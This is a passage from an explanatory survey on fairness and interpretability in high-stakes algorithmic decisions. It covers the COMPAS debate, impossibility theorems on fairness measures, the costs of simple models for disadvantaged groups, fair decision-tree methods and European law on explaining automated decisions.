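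Once the lender has the group counts, a readable tree becomes much more useful. An analyst can go through the leaves, find that the income question accounts for most of the gap, and ask whether a different question would predict repayment just as well. A lender with a forest could calculate the same approval rates but would struggle to trace the cause through a hundred trees. Transparency therefore helps more with explaining a bias that someone has measured than with finding it. Choosing a small tree may also itself harm disadvantaged groups, according to a theorem discussed below.

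### Why leaving out the protected feature is not enough

A tree that doesn't use race or sex looks fair to many readers, and some of the papers in the survey treat this as a test of fairness. Researchers call the idea "fairness through unawareness". Deck and colleagues reply that little or no use of a protected feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates between groups. Rates can still differ when a model leaves out the protected feature, because other features can act as proxies for it, as income does here. And when the groups start from different positions, a model may have to use group membership to make the rates equal.

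Using the protected feature can also make predictions fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests as predictors of success at college. Some students can afford coaching and a second attempt, so the same score may predict different levels of success in different groups. A model that ignores group membership would then misjudge some students, and removing the feature would make the model less fair. They add that a ban on protected features makes most sense if all other differences between groups come from personal choices, which is not the case where past injustice has shaped people's incomes.

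Researchers also disagree about whether a rule such as the lender's treats the groups alike. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) examine models whose outcomes look fair but whose reasoning is unfair. In their example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group and both are approved, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Popoola and Sheppard propose that the explanation of a decision should not depend on the person's group once the relevant features are fixed. The lender's tree meets this condition because two people with the same answers always take the same path.

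*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sets a stricter test. A second model tries to guess each person's group from the explanations of the decisions, and if it does better than chance, the treatment counts as unequal. Applying this idea to the lender's paths, one could guess group A for both approving leaves and group D for both refusing ones. Those guesses would be right for 644 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 600 for guessing A every time. The same tree therefore passes one recent test of equal treatment and fails a version of the other. Reading the tree more closely would not settle whether equal treatment means applying one rule to everybody or using only reasons unrelated to group.

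### What ProPublica found in COMPAS

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, calculated from 137 items of information. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for ProPublica that the software was biased against black people. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so the reporters worked from the scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. They kept those scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants with two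 years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: scored under 5, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63.0% | 59.1% |

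Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a score of 5 or more. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. The reporters calculated this without seeing the formula. This shows that people can detect unequal outcomes in a black box if they have its outputs, the later results and each person's group.

Northpointe replied with a different measure, predictive parity. COMPAS satisfied it because, among defendants with higher scores, similar shares of black and white people reoffended. In a separate response, Flores and colleagues found that the score was also well calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups.

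According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building the data set inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the predictive values, on which Northpointe's defence depended, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova shows that the two sides were measuring things that arithmetic ties together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

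FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of n, pn reoffend, and the score correctly flags pn(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) / PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

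With ProPublica's figures, the formula gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants, which matches the table. If Northpointe's score had a PPV of 61.4% and an FNR of 37.4% for both groups, the false positive rates would still be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because p differs. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with the same PPV for both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

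Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that give a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of 70%, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
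- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of positive cases. A short calculation shows why. Let μ be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases and x the average score of its negative cases. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

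μy + (1 − μ)x = μ, or (1 − μ)x = μ(1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If μ differs between the groups, only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy the equation for both, which means prediction is perfect.

The lender's tree, for example, is perfectly calibrated if each applicant's score is the repayment rate at their leaf. But 76% of group A repaid and only 63.5% of group D, so the groups' average scores must differ for those who repaid, those who didn't, or both. Applicants who repaid have an average score of 83% in group A and 75% in group D. For those who didn't, the averages are 54% and 44%.

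Kleinberg and colleagues note that the theorem applies to any way of computing the scores, including human judgment, even if the rule never uses group membership. Publishing a model therefore cannot remove the conflict. They also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. A lender could still reduce some gaps by finding features that identify good payers in group D more accurately, or by accepting less than perfect calibration in order to wrongly refuse fewer of them.

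The choice of measure has practical consequences. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a high score leads to a longer sentence. If the difference were twelve months, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants, even if the score were calibrated.

### What secrecy hid

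ProPublica also fitted a regression to test whether race itself affected the scores. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues object that the regression assumed a linear effect of age, whereas COMPAS scores seem to depend on age nonlinearly, so some of the effect attributed to race may be due to age.

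Without access to the COMPAS formula, the researchers estimated the effect of age from the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier record, so that only age affects them. The lowest scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by about 0.021 a year after 50, whereas the formula described in Northpointe's documentation would lower the score by the same amount every year. The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

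Their criticism of ProPublica is partly overstated. The published regression sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than treating the effect of age as a straight line. These bands are still crude, because a man of 26 and a man of 44 count as the same age, so the regression could attribute some of the effect of age to race. The critics' own reconstruction is also incomplete. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

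They also argue that ProPublica's comparison of error rates fails by its own standard. By adjusting for age and criminal history, the reporters implied that a score using only those factors would be fair, yet a model that uses only age has error rates as "unfair" as those of COMPAS. This is a good reason not to infer from unequal error rates that the formula is racially biased. But someone can consistently object both to a formula that uses race and to a system that wrongly flags innocent people from one group twice as often, and showing that the formula doesn't use race doesn't answer the objection to unequal errors.

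Two teams spent a great deal of effort on a question that anyone with the formula could have answered quickly. Rudin adds that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. People learned some of what they know about COMPAS from a public sample of its questionnaire, which asked defendants how often they barely had enough money to get by and whether a parent had ever been in jail. Readers can object to such questions without data on outcomes, and this is the most convincing support for the claim that transparency lets people see bias.

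### Three readable rules with the same gap

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether an open model could replace COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, finds rule lists that are provably optimal in the same sense as GOSDT's trees. From the Broward County records it produced the three-rule list that Rudin recommends:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
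2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Lists like this one averaged 66.5% accuracy across ten rounds of testing, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues allowed the program to use race, none of the optimal lists used it.

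The rules nevertheless had almost the same racial gaps as COMPAS. False positive rates were much higher for Black defendants, and false negative rates were much higher for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues attribute these gaps to the features, because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Age and past crimes act as proxies here, as income does for the lender.

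Replacing COMPAS with the list would still let a defendant check a score in seconds and show whether a miscounted offence had affected it, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do. Courts would no longer ask about a defendant's parents. Anyone could see that the first rule treats a 19-year-old man with a clean record as a likely reoffender, but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and could argue about whether that is acceptable. Angelino and colleagues say it is not clear that their models are fair.

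The change would not reduce the number of black defendants wrongly flagged, and a reader could not learn that number from the rules. Nor could a reader tell whether the records are a fair measure of crime, because a rule such as "more than three prior offences" contains nothing about how the police recorded those offences. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, both their count of past offences and the outcome the model predicts will be inflated. ProPublica quotes researchers who raise this possibility to explain why risk scores differ more by race in the United States than in Canada.

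*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists three problems with secret scores in courts: they may violate defendants' right to due process, their inputs are hard to check, and their fairness and performance are not independently guaranteed. Publishing a short rule list does much to solve the first two. To address the third, somebody still has to collect data on outcomes by group and decide which measure matters.

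Rudin and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency should take priority over other forms of fairness, because people can achieve it now but cannot agree on what makes an outcome fair. It is sensible for courts to address transparency first, since open models perform as well there as secret ones. The argument is less convincing as a claim that transparency matters more, because a defendant who was wrongly detained still has a complaint about the result even if the court showed him every step of the calculation.

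### Explanations that hide unfairness

Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a lender's forest relies heavily on postcode, and postcode is closely related to group. The lender could train many simple imitations of the forest, discard those that use postcode, and publish one that uses only income and savings and matches the forest's decisions for most applicants. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that such misleading imitations are possible. Datta and colleagues describe work by other researchers who trained models that discriminate while LIME and SHAP explanations show no sign of it.

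Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify a model as procedurally fair, however good the method. Deck and colleagues cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone, such as an applicant, who gets only a single explanation of their own case and has no access to the model cannot detect that the explanation is false.

The lender's tree is much harder to fairwash, because the lender publishes the same rule it uses to make decisions. Applicants or an auditor can compare the tree with actual decisions, and a single mismatch shows that the lender is using something else. This is probably the best fairness argument for intrinsically interpretable models.

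Even so, a lender can mislead people with a readable model. Thousands of trees may have almost the same accuracy, and Deck and colleagues warn that designers could choose among them to obscure a problem. A lender might pick a tree that uses income over one that uses postcode because it looks more respectable, although the approval gap is just as wide. The lender can also choose among true explanations. Rosa would have got the loan with either a higher income or a longer time in her job. A refusal letter that mentions only the job is accurate, but it steers her away from income, which accounts for most of the gap between the groups. An experiment by John-Mathews, which Deck and colleagues discuss, found that companies have an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to expose unfairness, because these attract fewer complaints.

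### Whether people feel fairly treated

A survey by Starke and colleagues found tentative evidence that explanations make decisions seem fairer. Deck and colleagues report that results are more consistent for informational fairness, people's sense of being properly informed, than for other kinds, though they still vary. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations of an automated decision could improve this sense, even compared with explanations from human decision makers, but Schlicker and colleagues found no such effect. Evidence on whether explanations make the procedure or the outcome seem fairer is mostly inconclusive.

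Lee and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because people can appreciate being given an explanation but object to what it shows them. A defendant who learns that COMPAS includes questions about his parents may think less of it. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who better understood statistical parity, a fairness measure that requires equal approval rates, liked it less.

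The result seems to affect people's sense of fairness more than the explanation does. Shulner-Tal and colleagues found that people tended to judge unfavourable decisions unfair whatever explanation they got. Rosa may therefore resent her refusal even after working through the tree, and accept her approval ten months later without reading the tree.

Explanations can also make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In an experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues, explanations raised participants' trust and their ratings of fairness even when the scenario had presented the model as unfair. Shin found that merely offering an explanation made the source more credible. A lender could therefore gain a reputation for fairness by publishing its tree, even if nobody had compared its approval rates for groups A and D. Deck and colleagues argue that designers should aim for people to regard a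 system as fair only when it is. For the lender, that would mean publishing each group's approval rate with the tree.

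## What simplicity costs disadvantaged groups, and trees built to be fair

The lender keeps its tree short so that people can read it, but a short tree leaves out most facts about an applicant, including ones that could show they are a good risk. At Rosa's leaf, someone with a year's wages in the bank gets the same refusal as someone with no savings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions a more complex rule could both choose better applicants and accept more people from a disadvantaged group. They agree that readable rules may be easier to check for bias, but think researchers had paid less attention to how simplifying can reduce fairness.

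### Grades, essays and two groups

Suppose a college judges 1,000 applicants on their grades and an essay. Each applicant's true merit, f, depends only on those two things. Half the applicants belong to a better-off group, A, and half to a disadvantaged group, D.

| Grades | Essay | True merit | Group A | Group D | Members of A per member of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.9 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
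| Strong | Weak | 0.6 | 140 | 70 | 2 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.1 | 70 | 290 | 0.24 |

Two people with the same grades and essay have the same merit, whatever their group. Group D is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have strong grades and essays, perhaps because they went to poorer schools. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require this pattern to hold at every level of merit. If A(x) and D(x) are the numbers of applicants in each group with features x, then

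A(x) / D(x) > A(x′) / D(x′) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

The last column of the table falls from 4 to 0.24 as merit falls, so the example meets this disadvantage condition.

Now suppose the college stops reading essays. It divides applicants into two cells, one for strong grades and one for weak grades, and ranks everyone in a cell by the cell's average merit. The leaves of a decision tree are cells of this kind, because each path fixes the answers to a few questions and leaves all other features free. A rule counts as simple if all its cells have this form and at least one combines people of different merit.

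Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency (the average merit of the people admitted) and its equity (the share of them who belong to group D). With 230 places, the college would draw lots among the 460 applicants with strong grades. The average merit of those admitted would be 0.763, and 26% would come from group D.

### A rule that is better on both counts

Fifty members of group D have both strong grades and strong essays. Their merit is 0.9, but the college gives them the same rank as everyone else with strong grades. If it admitted these 50 first and drew lots among the other 410 for the remaining 180 places, average merit would rise to 0.780 and group D's share to 35%.

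The first of the paper's two theorems shows that every simple rule can be improved in this way. Some other rule is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. A decision maker should therefore prefer that other rule, however they weigh efficiency against equity. Apart from the disadvantage condition, the theorem assumes only that different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average merit by coincidence.

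The proof takes a few people out of a cell and ranks them by their own merit. If the tree doesn't use group membership, each leaf contains the same kinds of people from both groups. The proof can then move up some of the leaf's highest-merit members of D, or move down some of its lowest-merit members of A. Either change raises both the average merit and the share of D near the top of the ranking. Moving only a few people barely changes the average merit of those who stay, so their cell keeps its place in the ranking.

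A tree that does use group membership may have leaves that each contain only one group. This case is harder to analyze because the tree can divide the two groups in different ways. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some members of A must still rank above members of D who have identical features. Moving a few of these D members up, a few of these A members down, or both, again improves the rule.

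### A new reason to use group membership

A college that reads essays and cares only about merit has no reason to consider an applicant's group, but it gains one if it stops reading them. Among applicants with strong grades, the average merit is 0.776 in group A and 0.725 in group D, because more members of A also wrote strong essays. The college could raise the average merit of its intake from 0.763 to 0.776 by ranking members of A first, and all 230 places would then go to group A.

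Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other theorem shows that every simplification of this kind creates the same incentive. The theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and has at least one cell of mixed merit. Under the disadvantage condition, A's members in a mixed cell are always more concentrated at the higher levels of merit, so their average merit is higher than that of D's members. Splitting the mixed cells by group therefore moves A's members up the ranking and D's members down, which makes the rule more efficient and less equitable.

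The lender in the loan example has no such incentive, because both groups repaid at the same rate at every leaf. Under the disadvantage condition, this could happen only if everyone at a leaf had the same chance of repaying. If savings also affect repayment and fewer members of group D have them, D's applicants will repay less often than other applicants at the same leaf. A lender that wants as many repayments as possible then has a reason to find out which applicants belong to D.

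A very short tree may even do better by splitting on group membership than on a feature that matters. Suppose applicants are suitable if they hold at least two of three qualifications, and 90% of group A and 10% of group D hold each qualification, independently of the others. If the groups are the same size and the tree has only one question, choosing people with a particular qualification gives a pool in which 91% are suitable, while choosing members of group A gives a pool in which 97% are.

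Something similar may have happened with "ban-the-box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial disparities in callbacks increased after the rules took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

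### Limits of the theorems

More information does not always help group D. If the college read the essays again and ranked applicants by true merit alone, it would fill all 230 places from the 250 people who are strong in both. Average merit would be much higher, but group D's share would be lower than with grades alone.

| How the college fills 230 places | Average merit | Group D's share |
|---|---|---|
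| Grades alone | 0.763 | 26% |
| Grades, with D's strongest 50 first | 0.780 | 35% |
| Grades, with group A first | 0.776 | 0% |
| True merit | 0.900 | 20% |

This explains why people may think simple rules are fairer. Group D is at a disadvantage in both grades and essays, so ignoring one of them can raise its share. The theorem shows only that some other rule is both fairer and more accurate than the simple one, and that rule may not be the most accurate available.

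The improved rule also gives priority to members of group D because of their group, which may be unlawful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could be defined by where people live or which schools they attended, which selectors often consider, rather than by a protected trait. Even where the law forbids using group membership, they think lawmakers should know the ban's drawbacks.

With a fixed number of places, a rule can sometimes do better without using group. The college could draw lots for 170 places among applicants with both strong grades and a strong essay, and for 60 among those with only a strong essay. Average merit would be 0.796 and group D's share about 28%, both better than with grades alone. But the college would reject 80 of its best applicants and admit weaker ones instead. The method also fails with 460 places, because the 460 applicants with strong grades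 are the best possible intake. In this example, only a rule that uses group can do at least as well at every admission rate, as the theorem requires.

Some improvements also require treating identical people differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which every better rule has to select only some of the applicants who share the same features and group, for instance by lot. An applicant who lost the draw could reasonably complain that the procedure was unfair to her, even though it helped her group.

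The disadvantage condition requires more than group D being worse off on average. In another of their examples, average merit is 0.182 in group A and 0.174 in group D. Yet D has the higher average among people with a certain qualification (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.05 against 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses once each is divided into the same subgroups. Here, using group membership alongside the qualification helps group D, and nobody can improve the resulting simple rule on both counts.

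The theorems also assume that the decision maker knows the true merit of every kind of applicant. A lender with 1,000 records has to estimate it, and a rule with hundreds of small cells could easily overfit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models.

### When the complex model is less fair

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The approval ratio in the table is a marginalised group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio is 0.71 for the lender's tree in the loan example.

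| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees, debiased | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression but had a wider gap between groups. Two corrections narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy. Reweighting gives some training records more influence to balance the outcomes between groups. Debiasing trains the model against a second model that predicts each applicant's group, and penalizes the first model when the second predicts correctly.

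These results are compatible with the theorem. A program that optimizes only for accuracy doesn't search for more equitable rules, and the college's most accurate rule was worse for group D too. But once Alcarva added fairness to the objective, the complex boosted trees beat the plain logistic regression on both measures.

However, the study is weak evidence. Its simple model is a logistic regression that could use dozens of features, so the study has little bearing on small trees. Alcarva inferred the group from surnames and postcodes and says that the models did not use it, yet reports a weight for it in the logistic regression. The approval figures are also inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 78.5%. A ratio of 0.67 and the reported gap of 5.7 percentage points imply approval rates of about 12% and 17%, and a model that approved so few people could not be that accurate when about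 85% of borrowers repaid.

Even a reliable ratio would not show whether a lender had treated anyone wrongly. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes disparity from discrimination; finding discrimination also requires a judgement about norms and context. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that simplicity and fairness conflict in theory, but that the trade-off in practice is complex and depends on the data.

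### Changing the decision at a leaf

A lender can make fairness one of its aims when it builds a tree. The easiest way is to keep the tree's questions and change the decision at some leaves. In 2010, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy proposed relabeling leaves this way until the gap between two groups falls to a chosen level. The table shows how several such changes would affect the lender's tree.

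| Change | Group A approved | Group D approved | Gap in points | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 54.5% | 22.5 | 190 |
| Approve at Rosa's leaf | 85.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 | 210 |
| Approve after a missed payment | 92.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 | 270 |
| Approve everybody | 100% | 100% | 0 | 290 |
| Refuse higher incomes | 17.0% | 19.5% | 2.5, in D's favour | 590 |

Approving the applicants at Rosa's leaf narrows the gap by ten points and adds only 20 errors. Approving those with a missed payment narrows it slightly more but adds 80 errors. If the lender will tolerate a gap of 15 points, it should therefore change Rosa's leaf to approve, which would give her the loan.

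If the tree approves applicants at Rosa's leaf, it makes the same decisions as the three-leaf tree, which has no job question. The smaller tree has the narrower gap here, so we shouldn't infer from the theorem that adding questions makes a tree fairer.

Even a lender that predicted every repayment correctly would have a 12.5-point gap in approval rates, because 76% of group A and 63.5% of group D repaid. To narrow the gap, it would have to approve some people who will default or refuse some who will repay. Whether it should do so depends partly on why the repayment rates differ, which the tree doesn't show.

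### Fairness in the search itself

Relabelling keeps the original questions, even if different questions would give a fairer tree with fewer errors. An exact search can consider the questions and the decisions together. Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, do this with integer programming, by adding a penalty for unfairness to the usual measure of error. In simplified form, the program minimises

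error rate + ρ × discrimination index

where ρ (rho) sets how much fairness matters. For yes–no decisions, the index compares each group's approval and refusal rates with the overall rates and adds up the differences. The lender approves 68% of all applicants, so the approval rates differ by 9 points for group A and 13.5 for group D. The refusal rates differ by the same amounts, which gives an index of 0.45. Approving at Rosa's leaf lowers the index to 0.25 and raises the error rate from 0.19 to 0.21, so it improves the score if ρ is above 0.1.

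Aghaei and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, which is explicitly treating similar people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is producing systematically different results for groups without using the trait explicitly. Their method can penalise either. They prove that if the outcomes in the training data show no disparate impact, a model whose errors fall equally on the groups will show none either. Equal errors don't guarantee this if past decisions were discriminatory. For instance, if a company never promoted women, a model could predict its promotions equally well for both sexes and still recommend only men.

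A penalty leaves the final gap uncertain, because the user has to try different values of ρ and see what happens. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, set a limit instead. For the lender, it would be

|approved in A / 600 − approved in D / 400| ≤ δ

where δ (delta) is the largest gap allowed. The integer program already traces each applicant's route to a decision, so the number approved in each group is just a sum of its variables. The limit therefore takes only two linear constraints, and the solver finds the most accurate tree that meets them. Other constraints can limit gaps in error rates, or compare approval rates only among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same number of past crimes.

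### The price on three data sets

Jo and colleagues tested their method on three standard data sets. The COMPAS data cover 6,172 people, and the task is to predict re-arrest while limiting gaps between racial groups. The Adult data, from a 1994 census, cover 30,162 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 while limiting gaps between men and women. For the German credit data, the method limits gaps between people aged 25 or younger and everyone else.

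The researchers built trees with at most one, two or three questions per path. They compared these trees with other fair trees and with three general methods for making models fairer, applied to models such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. They trained on three-quarters of the data and tested on the rest, using five random splits.

At the same level of disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the fair tree. On the German data, a random forest was about 6 points more accurate than a fair tree with two questions per path. On COMPAS, a neural network was about 3 points more accurate. The average may slightly overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a tree, because it compares the tree with whichever complex model did best at each level of disparity.

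The comparison also covers only levels of disparity that both kinds of model reached. The fair trees consistently kept disparities below 5 points on new cases, which the other methods rarely did. On the COMPAS data, none of the neural network's results had a disparity below 15 points. Someone who insists on near-equal rates might therefore have to use a tree, at least among the methods tested.

Near-equality between groups is less impressive if the tree achieves it by making the same prediction for almost everyone. On COMPAS, the fair trees' accuracy ranged from 55% to 68%. Predicting that nobody will be re-arrested would be right for about 55% of people in these data and would give all groups exactly the same rate. A court should check how accurate a tree is at the chosen limit, as well as the size of the gap.

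The exact search used by Jo and colleagues produced trees that were 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than those from Kamiran and colleagues' relabelling method, when both methods used the same two groups and the same definition of fairness. The earlier penalty method did about as well as the new one, but took at least ten times as long and could handle only approval rates. Jo and colleagues allowed three hours for each run, which was often too short to prove that a tree with three questions per path was optimal, and they trained on only 2,700 people from the Adult data.

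To measure how much interpretability the trees offered in return, they counted the parameters each model needs for a prediction. A full tree with two questions per path has 7 (three questions and four leaves), while the random forest on the COMPAS data has 59,126. The count captures this main difference, but it also makes logistic regression, with 6 parameters on the same data, slightly more interpretable than the tree. Most people would probably find the tree easier to work through.

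### Fair trees for Swiss job seekers

Another approach changes the data before building the tree. The Swiss study by Bearth and colleagues, mentioned earlier, replaces each feature with a person's rank among people of the same sex and nationality. A Swiss man who earned more than 40% of Swiss men and a foreign woman who earned more than 40% of foreign women get the same value for past earnings. An ordinary tree-building program then uses these ranks. No single feature can reveal a person's sex or nationality, but combinations of features still can, because the method adjusts each feature separately.

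The study used records of 64,262 unemployed people from 2003. The researchers estimated how many of the next 31 months people would spend in work under different rules for assigning them to training programmes. They measured unfairness by the association between a person's programme and their sex and nationality, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Rule | Average months in work | Association with sex and nationality |
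|---|---|---|
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box, adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that ignores sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fair tree, readable in the original units | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| A computer course for everybody | 17.87 | 0 |

The ordinary tree had a much stronger association than the black box, although it used neither sex nor nationality. Here the simpler rule was less fair, the opposite of Alcarva's result. Adjusting the features removed most of the association and barely reduced employment.

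The small loss from making the trees fair is less encouraging than it sounds, because even the tree that ignored fairness kept people in work only about a hundredth of a month longer than sending everyone to a computer course, which treats everyone the same and needs no tree. The adjusted black box did better than the fair tree on both time in work and fairness. On these data, choosing a readable rule meant about a quarter of a month less in work per person and somewhat less fairness.

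The fair tree also left some people better off and others worse off, which the averages don't show. About 90% of people were in groups whose average expected time in work was the same as under the ordinary tree. Another 5% were in groups that lost between one and two months on average, and 5% were in groups that gained about as much. The people who gained or lost tended to be older, with lower past earnings and fewer qualifications, so the losses from making the tree fair fell mainly on people who were already in a weak position.

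### What transparency adds

A constraint keeps approval rates close between groups on the training data, and a test on new cases shows whether they stay close. The same checks work for a black box, and the adjusted Swiss black box did better on them than the tree. However, a reader can see how a fair tree reaches its rates.

In the loan example, refusing everyone with a higher income would reduce the gap to 2.5 points. The tree shows that this would mean turning away 500 applicants, 90% of whom would repay. An official who saw only the gap would miss this and might be pleased with the result. Approving applicants at Rosa's leaf leaves a wider gap but is a far more sensible policy. The tree shows that this means lending to a group in which 42% repaid, so readers can argue about whether the lender or somebody else should bear the losses.

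On its adjusted scale, the Swiss tree appears to apply the same cut-off ranks to everyone. When Bearth and colleagues convert the ranks back into ages and francs, the tree first divides people by sex and nationality, then applies different thresholds to each group. It also assigns some people whose value falls exactly on a threshold to a branch at random. Job seekers might accept these rules as necessary for equal access to training, or object to them as unequal treatment, but they could do neither if they saw only the adjusted version.

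## What the law requires of models in high-stakes decisions

None of the main European and American rules on credit and medical models requires a readable model. Some give people a right to reasons for a decision, while others call for evidence that the model works. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Readable model | Reasons for a single decision | Evidence of performance | Main aim |
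|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law on automated decisions | Not required | Required | Not required | Fair procedure |
| EU AI Act on high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Not required, but users must be able to interpret the output | Required | Required | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| US credit law on refusals | Not required | Required | Not required | Fairness |
| US guidance on banks' models | One optional check | Not covered | Recommended | Reliability |
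| US exemption for medical software | Not required, but clinicians must be able to review the basis | Required | Summary recommended | Safety |

### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, legislation authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

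Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the EU answered much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that implied very good credit standing. It declined to reveal more, citing a trade secret.

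The Court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation. An explanation that imitates a forest's decisions using different features would presumably not meet this requirement. The explanation need not be complete, but CK must be able to understand it easily, so sending her a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

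An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the formula, CK's value on each factor and a year of other scores for checking, but the Court of Justice did not make this the standard. Where an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

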